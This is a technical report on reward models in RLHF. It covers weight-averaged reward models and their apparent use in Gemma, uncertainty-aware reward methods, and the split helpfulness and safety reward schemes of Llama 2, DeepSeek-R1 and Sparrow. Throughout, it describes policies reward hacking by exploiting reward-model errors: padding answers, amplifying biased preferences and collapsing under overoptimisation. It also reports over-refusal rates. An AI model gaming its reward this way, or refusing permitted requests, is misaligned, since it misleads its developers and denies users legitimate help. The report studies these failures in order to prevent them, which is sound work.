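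Weight averaging left most of the memorisation in place. A reward model that had learned nothing from the swapped labels would agree with them only where it misjudged the true preference, which should be about 23% of the time given the accuracy of about 77% on held-out pairs. For the pair of models plotted in the paper's main comparison, agreement with the swapped labels stayed between roughly 45% and 50%, with or without averaging. Averaging more than two models might reduce it further.

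Their explanation for the difference comes from a simplified reward model with two layers, one that detects features of the text and one that assigns points to them. Suppose a training run learns to use some feature with probability p. When it does, the detector and its output weight are both present, and when it does not, both are absent. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a strength of p. Averaging the parameters gives the detector an average strength of p and the output weight an average strength of p, and the merged model multiplies the two:

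score averaging: p    weight averaging: p × p = p²

Suppose 90% of runs learn to check whether a summary covers the main point of a post, while 20% learn a quirk that fits some mislabelled examples. Score averaging gives these features strengths of 0.90 and 0.20. Weight averaging squares those strengths to 0.81 and 0.04, so the useful feature outweighs the quirk by about 20 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1. In a network with L layers, the exponent would be L instead of 2, and rare features would fade faster as layers were added.

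The derivation assumes unlimited training data, infinitely many members and features that do not overlap, so it is better read as an intuition than as a prediction. It also assumes that good features are common across runs and bad ones are rare. Weight averaging would suppress a correct but subtle feature that few runs learn, along with the noise. A bias that every run learns has p = 1, so squaring p does not reduce it.

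### The summarisation experiments

The main experiments used TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task on which Eisenstein and colleagues had tested ensembles. Variants of GPT-3 wrote the summaries in the training data. The preference labels came from PaLM-L, a large Google language model that the researchers prompted to reason about each pair and choose the better summary. The reward models were PaLM-XXS, a small model from the same family, and the policies were the somewhat larger PaLM-XS.

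Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 comparisons described above. WARM averaged the weights of the top M models, with M set to 2, 6 or 10. Adding members from worst to best instead gave lower accuracy. The single-model baseline was the top-ranked member, so it benefited from the same selection. But the ranking relied on labelled summaries from PaLM-XS policies, the kind of model about to be trained, so a developer would have to collect such labels to select members this way.

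The researchers measured the results by control reward and win rate. The control reward was the score from a separate PaLM-XS reward model, which was larger than the ones used in training, came from different pretraining and reached 80.1% accuracy on the ranking comparisons. The win rate used PaLM-L as the judge.

In best-of-n selection, WARM's picks had a higher control reward than those of the two best single reward models or a two-member score ensemble, and WARM did better with six members than with two. WARM's pick from up to 1,000 summaries beat a random summary in as many as 92.5% of PaLM-L's comparisons.

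During policy training, reward hacking appeared as a control reward that rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. WARM reached a higher peak and postponed the collapse, and both effects were larger with six members than with two. Ten members delayed the collapse further but did not raise the best win rate. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the four extra members were individually weaker. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which used WARM as a baseline, treated six as the recommended number. WARM also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needed, because the policy could move further before the reward stopped being useful. WARM's advantage held when a quarter of the labels were swapped.

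After 3,500 training steps, the policy trained with WARM at M = 6 beat its supervised starting model in 99.8% of PaLM-L's comparisons. Its win rate against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model was 79.4%, the paper's headline result.

PaLM-L judged those wins and had also labelled the training data for every reward model. The result therefore shows that WARM helped the policy produce summaries that PaLM-L rated highly. This is a fair test of overoptimisation, since the policy could have gained reward without improving by PaLM-L's ratings, but it is weaker evidence about people's preferences. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of labelling agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But if PaLM-L's labels favoured longer summaries, the reward models would learn that bias, the policy would exploit it, and PaLM-L would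 count the result as a win. The choice of checkpoint also slightly favoured WARM, because the one at 3,500 steps had the highest win rate of any policy against the starting model, again as judged by PaLM-L.

The 79.4% figure compares WARM with a single reward model, and the paper has much less evidence on how WARM compares with an ensemble. To save compute, the researchers tested only two-member score ensembles in policy training. At that size, WARM had the higher control reward and the ensemble began reward hacking earlier. The researchers did not test WARM against a larger ensemble, one that penalises disagreement, or one whose members came from separate pretraining runs.

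An outside comparison was less favourable to WARM. Fu and Xue trained policies on general instructions, using human preference labels and reward models with 1.1 billion parameters, and scored the results with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. WARM generally scored below the better versions of their own method, which is also a form of weight averaging. Their method trains several copies of parts of the network together inside one reward model, then merges the copies. Fu and Xue averaged only three members for WARM and were testing a competitor to it, so the result is weak evidence of how well WARM can perform.

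### Whether WARM is uncertainty-aware

WARM does not meet the strict definition, because the merged model gives a single score with no interval around it, and policy training uses that score like any other. In the earlier example of answers A and B, a merged model that closely approximated the ensemble's mean would favour B, and the developer would not see that the members had disagreed about B. A developer could keep the separate members and compare their scores on a sample of responses, but WARM does not include this step.

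Ramé and colleagues list the loss of disagreement among WARM's limitations, but note in its defence that Eisenstein and colleagues found a simple average about as good as rules that use disagreement. If that holds generally, discarding the disagreement does little harm. WARM still belongs in the category of conservative reward use.

The greater loss may come from requiring all members to share a pretrained model, because in Google's study ensembles from one pretraining run gained less than half as much on TL;DR as ensembles from separate runs. WARM's members differ in learning rates and checkpoints as well as random seeds, but these differences cannot remove an error that comes from pretraining.

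Weight-averaged reward models also cannot remove a bias in the labels. In Ramé and colleagues' example, if every member model relies mainly on summary length, the merged model probably will too. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examined a related problem by testing whether three improved reward-model designs, including WARM, could stop RLHF from amplifying a biased preference. None did, because all three scored biased responses above unbiased ones. During policy training, the share of biased responses rose fastest with WARM and eventually reached 100%. The bias grew more slowly with the other two designs, but so did the policy's win rate, so WARM may simply have been more efficient at teaching the policy whatever the labels favoured, including the bias.

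### From Gemma 1 to Gemma 4

The first Gemma report, *Gemma* (2024), appeared two months after the WARM paper and does not mention weight averaging. The Gemma team at Google DeepMind collected preference pairs from human raters, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model and trained the policy against it with a new reinforcement learning algorithm that they did not name. To guard against reward hacking, they had a more capable language model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models, and used the same comparisons to choose hyperparameters.

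*Gemma 2* (2024) describes averaging policies, not reward models. The team ran its training pipeline several times with different hyperparameters and averaged the resulting language models. The paper cites "Ramé et al., 2024" for this, which is easy to mistake for the WARM paper because the first author and year are the same. The citation refers to WARP ("weight averaged rewarded policies"), a later paper about merging policies after reinforcement learning. Merging policies may improve the released model, but it does not correct the reward scores used to train them.

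The team also replaced the reward model with one "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" and more oriented towards multi-turn conversations. For the largest Gemma 2 policy, which has 27 billion parameters, the reward model would have about 270 billion. An ensemble of five such models would occupy about 2.7 terabytes of memory. The report does not link the reward model's size to any choice between ensembles and averaging, but a method that needs only one model for scoring is clearly appealing at this scale.

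*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025) describes the models' reinforcement learning phase as based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP. It names WARM again when listing the rewards used in training, which include "weight averaged reward models" trained on human feedback data. The other rewards in that list came from running the model's code and from checking answers to mathematics problems, so weight averaging applied to the learned part of the reward.

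BOND, the remaining method, changes how the policy learns from a reward. Best-of-n selection improves answers but requires the model to generate n of them for each prompt. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy so that a single answer resembles the one best-of-n would have picked. The training loss combines two forms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One discourages the policy from missing kinds of answer that best-of-n would select, and the other discourages it from giving answers that best-of-n would reject. The reward model's scores still determine which answer is best, so BOND can teach the policy a reward error just as ordinary RLHF can. Of these three methods in Gemma 3, only WARM works on the reward itself.

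Gemma 3's use of weight-averaged reward models is the best grade of evidence. The original experiments used PaLM-L's labels and a single summarisation task, whereas the Gemma 3 team trained its reward models on human feedback and its policies for conversation, instruction-following and many languages.

The evidence that Gemma 4 used weight-averaged reward models is indirect. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3" and lists the addition of a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, as a significant difference. It does not mention reward models or cite the WARM, WARP or BOND papers. Six of the seven people who wrote the WARM paper are among Gemma 4's core contributors, so the team had the expertise to keep using the method. It is reasonable to guess that they did, but "similar" would also describe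 a recipe that kept the distillation and verifiable rewards and replaced the learned reward model with something else.

### What Google has not published about the recipe

The Gemma 3 report gives the idea but omits nearly everything needed to reproduce or evaluate it. The team does not state how many reward models it averaged, how large they were, or whether one merged model served all four policy sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The report also does not describe how the averaged models differed, how many preference pairs they were trained on, or how heavily their score was weighted against the rewards for code and mathematics. It does not explain what was improved in the "improved versions". Nothing in the report suggests that the improved WARM includes a measure of disagreement between reward models, which would make it uncertainty-aware, though it could in principle.

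The most important omission is a comparison of Gemma 3 with and without weight-averaged reward models. The team describes the report's ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure its effect, as covering architecture changes and vision abilities. The overall results don't isolate the effect of the reward models either. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a preliminary rating of 1338 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models' answers, and the Gemma 2 model of the same size had 1220. Given that 118-point difference, people would be expected to prefer the newer model about 66% of the time. But the team had also changed the pretraining data, the architecture, the distillation method and the other rewards, any of which could have produced the gain.

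Distillation makes the reward model's contribution even harder to isolate. Besides reinforcement learning, Gemma 3 was also trained to imitate a large instruction-tuned teacher model. Some of Gemma 3's behaviour must therefore come from whatever rewards shaped the teacher, which the report does not describe.

The same gaps limit any inference from Gemma to Gemini, Google's flagship family. The Gemma 3 team says its models were designed together with Gemini, and the first Gemma report states that its Bradley–Terry reward model was similar to Gemini's. However, these reports tend to mention when the two families share a component. The Gemma 3 team notes that it used Gemini 2.0's tokenizer, the program that divides text into units, but does not say that the families share weight-averaged reward models. Small open models and a flagship also face different constraints. Gemma can learn from a stronger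 teacher, which the largest Gemini model may not have, and Gemini's training involves longer tasks with tools, for which other rewards may matter more. The post-training overview in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) names verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards" but not weight averaging.

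## Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

A weight-averaged reward model does not indicate how reliable each score is, and a full ensemble multiplies the compute required, so researchers have looked for ways to get an error estimate from one large network. Most of these methods keep the main body of the network, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and change only the small part that turns the embedding into a score.

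### Where the error estimate comes from

A reward model with a second output can predict both a mean and a variance for each response. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), co-written by researchers at the Chinese developer Baichuan, uses a predicted distribution to capture noise and disagreement in human preferences. It estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing an ensemble of such models.

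Quantiles describe the spread in more detail. A model trained on rated responses can predict the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the rating. For the 95th percentile, the training loss is 0.95 when the estimate is one point below the actual rating and 0.05 when it is one point above. Training therefore raises the estimate until only about 5% of ratings exceed it.

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to correct a reward model's uncertainty intervals. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain only 820 of 1,000 held-out ratings. The developer widens all the intervals by the same rule until they contain 901 ratings, one more than 900 to correct for the finite sample. If new responses come from the same source as the held-out ones, the widened intervals will contain the true rating at least 90% of the time on average. Policy training breaks that condition because it changes the responses.

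A Bayesian last layer starts from a score that is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Instead of keeping only the best weights, it approximates the whole range of weights that fit the data with a normal distribution. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a response with embedding z is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs, z_w and z_l are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how tightly the weights are held near zero before any data are used. H measures how much the two responses in the training pairs differ in each direction. If an embedding has two entries, accuracy and humour, λ is 1, and the responses in each of 99 pairs differ by one unit of accuracy and not at all in humour, then H is 100 for accuracy and 1 for humour. A response with one unit of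 accuracy and no humour has u = 0.1, and a response with one unit of humour and no accuracy has u = 1.

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves this H unchanged, so 99 consistently biased labels reduce the uncertainty as much as 99 accurate ones.

The remaining methods build a small ensemble from a single network. Some use the output heads or adapters described earlier, which are small additions to a shared network; the adapters are usually low-rank (LoRA). Others use Monte Carlo dropout, in which the developer scores the same response repeatedly, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. In both cases, u is the standard deviation of the scores.

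### Lowering a reward or reducing its influence

The pessimistic reward subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty:

r̃ = r − k·u

In the earlier example of 2.0 ± 0.2 against 2.4 ± 1.5, the better-supported response scores higher for any k above about 0.31. The variance penalty of Hahami and colleagues, u²/2β, is exact for a Bayesian last layer because its distribution is normal. With β at 0.5, this penalty reduces the two rewards to 1.96 and 0.15. Squaring u makes calibration more important, because overestimating u by a factor of two quadruples the penalty.

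Part of the spread in reward models' raw scores comes from their different zero points. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of their scores for preferred responses ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. The gap between a model's scores for preferred and rejected responses doesn't depend on its zero point, and the variance of this gap was smaller, averaging 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning.

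*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used the variance among ten reward models, each built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, to modify PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting policies earned less variable rewards than policies trained with ordinary PPO. This consistency does not necessarily mean that their responses were better on average.

Down-weighting keeps the score but reduces its effect on the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, by researchers at Zhejiang University, the social media company Xiaohongshu and elsewhere, proposes a method called UARM for use with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO the policy writes several responses to one prompt. Each response's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard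 deviation. UARM changes this to

Aᵢ = [s² / (s² + nᵢ)] · (rᵢ − μ) / s

where μ is the group mean, nᵢ is a noise variance derived from the width of response i's interval, and s² is the group's reward variance minus the average noise variance. The bracket is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for an unreliable one.

The paper illustrates the problem with a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise answer scores 8.0, a padded and heavily formatted one scores 20.0, and the group of four answers averages 9.0. Ordinary GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others, UARM's formula cuts the padded answer's advantage to about +0.40.

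But the concise answer's advantage also falls, to about −0.22, because the padded answer still counts fully towards the group mean. Weighting the mean the same way would lower it to about 6.1 and put the concise answer above average. The formula for nᵢ also divides the full width of the interval by a factor meant for half the width. If errors are normal, this makes the noise variance four times too large and the method more conservative than its assumptions imply.

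### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

Most papers on reward uncertainty adopt one method without comparing it with others. *RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, compared four: twenty small output heads, eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout with twenty random masks. It applied dropout to models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit reward depends on how much more probable a response is under the policy than under its starting model.

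The team started from either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models were Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The team tested the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required. The three training datasets had about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and the final test was RewardBench.

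Accuracy was the share of test pairs on which the preferred response had the higher score. A prediction counted as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. To combine the two, the team used

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

where T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the confident ones among them. A model that is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and confident on 60 of those and 5 of its mistakes, scores about 0.58.

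The calibration measures compared predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. If a model predicts 80% for a group of pairs and the predicted response wins 72% of the time, the error for that group is 8 points. An error counts against the upper and lower bounds only when the actual frequency falls outside them. Very wide bounds do well on that measure but distinguish almost nothing, so the team also needed the combined score.

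No method was best in every setting, and results depended most on the model's size and starting point. The Bayesian layer and the output heads, which leave the main network frozen, did much better starting from Skywork models than from general Qwen3 models, where they trailed the adapters and dropout. The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings but was behind the output heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the team attributes to overconfidence. With output heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model, the calibration of the bounds suddenly worsened.

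A developer could reasonably conclude from this that a good reward model should come before an elaborate uncertainty method. However, the team deliberately left out policy training, and RewardBench's fixed pairs do not include responses that a policy has found by exploiting these particular reward models. Wide intervals are most needed for those responses.

### UARM's offline results

The UARM team started from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, and predicted ratings in three datasets: helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. For each method, the team took the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and calculated R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

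| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM outperforms the best competitor by a small but consistent margin. The abstract of *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also says the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments contain no policy training, and the paper leaves that evaluation to future work. The paper acknowledges that a severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable. The intervals also mix disagreement among raters with epistemic uncertainty.

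### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds caution into the reward model's scores. Its method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. It samples several responses to a prompt and finds the one the reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while still requiring the model to predict the human preference labels. High scores should then fall unless the labels support them.

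The researchers used Pythia, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, for both policy and reward model. On TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task, a larger language model compared the results with human-written summaries. Best-of-64 selection won 39.2% of comparisons with PET's reward and 32.0% with the ordinary one. The results for PPO were:

| Reward | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
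|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, PPO collapsed on the ordinary reward but not on PET's reward, even though PET's policy moved far from the starting model. But PET's policy scored 40.8%, barely above the 40.2% for an ordinary reward with a KL penalty. In direct comparisons with six other policies, PET's policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. When the task was to continue IMDB film reviews positively, PET reached 98.3% positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

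PET lowers unsupported scores without measuring how uncertain they are, so it counts as conservative reward use. Its results are evidence that lowering these scores can replace the KL penalty in a small model, but they don't show that any uncertainty estimate is accurate.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Developers can also seek labels for the responses a reward model is uncertain about, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips, instead of penalising those responses. Google DeepMind researchers have published two studies of this approach for language models.

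In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had the small Gemini Nano model write 100 replies to each prompt. They then used a reward model with ten output heads to select two replies for comparison. The best selection method, double Thompson sampling, picks a head at random and takes the reply it scores highest, then does the same with another randomly chosen head, so both replies have some chance of being the best. This method needed about a tenth of the 30,000 comparisons that ordinary sampling took to reach the same performance. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked well early on but later fell behind, perhaps because it used labels on replies already known to be poor. The language model stayed fixed, and the reward model only selected among its replies.

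Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the policy as well, using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Their reward model has 100 extra heads, which increase its parameter count by less than 5%. Each head includes a small random network that stays fixed during training, so the heads' predictions keep differing until data corrects them. The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the heads. For a prompt asking for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

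This algorithm used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard RLHF trained on 200,000. The paper's larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons, is an extrapolation. Uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold gain, because the algorithm also updates the reward model and policy after every batch of 64 prompts, while the baseline collects all its labels first. A version with frequent updates but randomly chosen pairs also beat the baseline.

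Both studies replaced human labellers with larger Gemini-based reward models, which also judged the results. The simulated labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, exactly as the training of the reward models assumes, but human choices may not. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from selecting comparisons on which reward models disagreed, but they used human labels and a fixed set of comparisons. Either difference could explain why the Google studies got better results.

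In the 2026 algorithm, uncertainty affects only the choice of labels. The policy still trains on the main head's score without any adjustment for uncertainty, so its reward includes the full amount of any error that the new labels fail to correct.

A reward model's uncertainty can also determine when to consult a stronger judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon and Georgia Tech, sends uncertain pairs to a stronger language model and uses the reward model for the rest. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending randomly chosen pairs at the same cost. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), similarly calls for AI judges with well-calibrated uncertainty that ask for guidance when they need it. The plan presents this as a research aim and notes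 that language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty.

### Use in released models

Neither of Google's papers on label selection names a released model trained this way. Asghari and colleagues ran a research test, though it was close to product development because they used a Gemma model and prompts from an internal collection that Google routinely uses for post-training.

The reports on InstructGPT, Rufus-Air and Gemma 3 describe learned rewards without mentioning an error estimate for each score. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update doesn't make clear whether its rewards had such estimates. These few documents don't show whether other models were trained with them.

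A report that mentions "confidence" would not settle the matter either, because the word often refers to the policy's confidence in its own answer. For example, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* describes a method that samples several lines of reasoning and weights each one's vote by the probability the language model gave it. A policy can be almost certain of an answer unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The dropout method in *RewardUQ* comes closest to measuring the policy's confidence, because it calculates the reward from the policy's probabilities. But u measures how much that reward changes when parts of the network are switched off, not how probable the answer is.

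Compute is a weaker reason to avoid these methods than to avoid full ensembles. For example, Rufus-Air's reward model belongs to the Skywork series, which produced the best results in *RewardUQ*, and adding a Bayesian last layer to that model would take little extra computation. There is no evidence yet from a large-scale training run that using such an estimate produces a policy that people judge to be better.

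## Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and how they are combined

Several developers of released models train one policy against two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The two models can disagree and both be right, whereas disagreement within an ensemble is a sign of error because its members all predict the same judgment. For example, clear instructions for making a bomb deserve a high helpfulness score and a low safety score. The developer therefore needs a rule for combining the two scores into one reward, and the published schemes differ mainly in that rule.

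*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, gives the fullest account. It describes the data, the reward models and the rule for combining their scores in training Llama 2-Chat, a family of open-weight chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta has released several generations of models since then, but few later reports are as specific.

### Why Meta trained two reward models

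Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose one, following either helpfulness guidelines or safety guidelines. They also recorded how strongly they preferred it, and Meta used this rating in the reward models' loss. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and labelled each response safe or unsafe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Of the remaining safety pairs, both responses were safe in 47%, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred response was safe in 18%.

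Touvron and colleagues cite earlier findings that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for one reward model to do well on both. A single model would have to pick the better of two answers and also tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones, because a refusal is a good answer only to the adversarial ones.

Meta trained both of its reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. For the helpfulness model, it used all of its own helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal share sampled from its safety data and from public datasets. For the safety model, it used all of its own safety data and Anthropic's public harmlessness data, plus helpfulness comparisons that made up 10% of the mix. Adding these helpfulness comparisons helped most on pairs in which both responses were safe.

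Their accuracy on held-out comparisons was:

| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness, one response "significantly better" | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety, all | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Safety, one response "significantly better" | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Each reward model did best on its own kind of data, which Touvron and colleagues suggest is due to tension between the two goals. But the safety model trailed by 7.0 points on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model trailed by only 1.7 points on safety. The helpfulness model was trained on plenty of both kinds of data, so it comes close to the single mixed model that Meta decided against. The stronger argument for a separate safety model is its performance on the clearest safety cases, where it was wrong 5.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model.

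In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested Meta's reasoning directly, though on much smaller models. They trained 54 reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on Anthropic's public preference data, using only the helpfulness pairs, only the harmlessness pairs, or both. On test prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, the harmlessness-only models preferred the answer to the refusal just 5.8% of the time.

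To measure what joint training loses, Tanwar and Atanasova counted how many of the test items that at least one of the two specialist models got right the mixed model also got right. The share averaged 62% on safety tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. This is a strict standard, because two specialists that differ will together get more items right than any single model could. Three models guessing at random between two answers would score 50% on this measure. In plain accuracy, the mixed models averaged 50.3% over the seventeen helpfulness tasks, against 51.3% for the helpfulness-only models, so they lost little of what helpfulness training had taught. Their main loss was the harmlessness models' resistance to answers that look helpful but don't follow the instruction.

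The study's evidence about the cause is more persuasive. Nearly half of the neurons most active for helpfulness were also among the most active for harmlessness. When the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, its scores moved in one direction if the activity came from a helpfulness-only model and in the opposite direction if it came from a harmlessness-only model. At least in models of this size, the two goals compete for the same parts of the network.

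### Meta's rule

For each response g to a prompt p, Meta had a safety score R_s and a helpfulness score R_h, both between 0 and 1. The team had also tagged the prompts that might draw out an unsafe response. The combined reward was:

R_c(g | p) = R_s(g | p), if p is tagged as risky or R_s(g | p) < 0.15

R_c(g | p) = R_h(g | p), otherwise

R̃_c(g | p) = whiten(logit(R_c(g | p))), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z))

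The logit undoes the function that mapped the reward model's raw output to a value between 0 and 1. Whitening then rescales the rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Touvron and colleagues found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, which they subtracted afterwards. They used this reward with PPO in the last rounds of training. The earlier rounds used only rejection sampling, which trains the policy on the highest-scoring of several responses.

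If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.90 and a safety score of 0.10, the reward is the safety score, whose logit is about −2.2. If the safety score is 0.20 instead, the reward is the helpfulness score, whose logit is about +2.2. In a batch where the logits average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, whitening turns these into −1.6 and +0.6, so a difference of 0.10 in the safety score moves the response from well below average to above average.

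Almost all of that change happens at the threshold. A safety score just under 0.15 gives a reward of about −1.7 before whitening, and one just over it gives +2.2. Above the threshold, the safety score has no effect on an untagged prompt, so 0.16 and 0.99 give the same reward. On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score never counts, so the response with a safety score of 0.20 would receive −1.4.

The rule doesn't always put safety first, either. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of −1.8, while a perfectly safe but nearly useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.10 receives −2.2. Training would favour the response that the safety model had flagged. This matters if the tagging misses a dangerous prompt and the helpfulness model gives refusals very low scores.

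### What the 0.15 threshold catches

Touvron and colleagues report that the threshold has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. This means that 89% of the responses it flags are unsafe, and it misses 45% of unsafe responses.

Both figures come from prompts that annotators wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour. The make-up of the full safety dataset suggests that about 44% of the responses to such prompts are unsafe, in which case the threshold wrongly flags about 5% of the safe ones. Untagged prompts are mostly ordinary requests. If only 1% of the responses to them were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about nine flags in ten would be mistaken. The real share is probably lower, since few answers to everyday questions look dangerous, but a precision of 0.89 on adversarial prompts is weak evidence of the threshold's precision on untagged prompts, where it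 matters most.

Because the threshold's recall is only 0.55, the rule depends heavily on the tags. Raising the threshold would catch more unsafe responses to untagged prompts, but it would also override the helpfulness score for more of the safe ones.

### Priority, not uncertainty

The 0.15 rule sets a priority between helpfulness and safety. It does not account for uncertainty, although the score it uses resembles a probability. It treats a safety score of 0.30 the same way however much data supports it. An uncertainty-aware version would compare the threshold with a lower bound on the score, so 0.30 ± 0.20 would count as unsafe but 0.30 ± 0.02 would not.

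Meta allowed for the safety model's errors when it chose the threshold, since it had measured precision and recall, but that allowance is fixed for all of training and does not vary from score to score. The two-model scheme is better described as conservative reward use. If the helpfulness model overrates a dangerous answer, a second model trained on different data may override it. This protects only against errors about safety. A harmless answer that is padded, flattering or invented still passes the threshold and keeps its inflated helpfulness score.

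To test how the balance of data affected the policy, Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and raised the safety samples in steps from none to about 100,000. The average safety score rose sharply, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, which weakens the result, but the team also counted false refusals with a separate classifier. With all the safety data included, the policy wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. It refused far more often on 210 prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". The report does not compare the combination rule with any alternative, so it is unclear how much of Llama 2-Chat's safety came from the rule and how much from the data.

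### Letting the prompt choose the reward model

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used a simpler switch for its R1 reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the response:

Reward_general = RM_helpful + Reward_format, for prompts in the helpfulness dataset

Reward_general = RM_safety + Reward_format, for prompts in the safety dataset

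Reward_format checks the response's layout. The total reward for a whole batch also included rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.

The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs labelled by another DeepSeek model. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe on its own, so the model's scores have a fixed zero point. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

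DeepSeek's switch has no counterpart to Meta's 0.15 threshold, so the safety model would not score an unsafe response to a prompt from the helpfulness dataset. DeepSeek used its learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

### Adding the scores

Another approach gives every response both kinds of score and adds them. DeepMind did this in 2022 with Sparrow, a research chatbot built on its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, broke good behaviour down into 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time, then recorded whether it had. A rule reward model learned from these records to estimate the probability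 that a response kept each rule, and a preference reward model learned which responses people liked. The reward for Sparrow's statements was

R = R̃_pr + (1/n) Σ R̃_rule,i − (βT + γ · 1[invalid])

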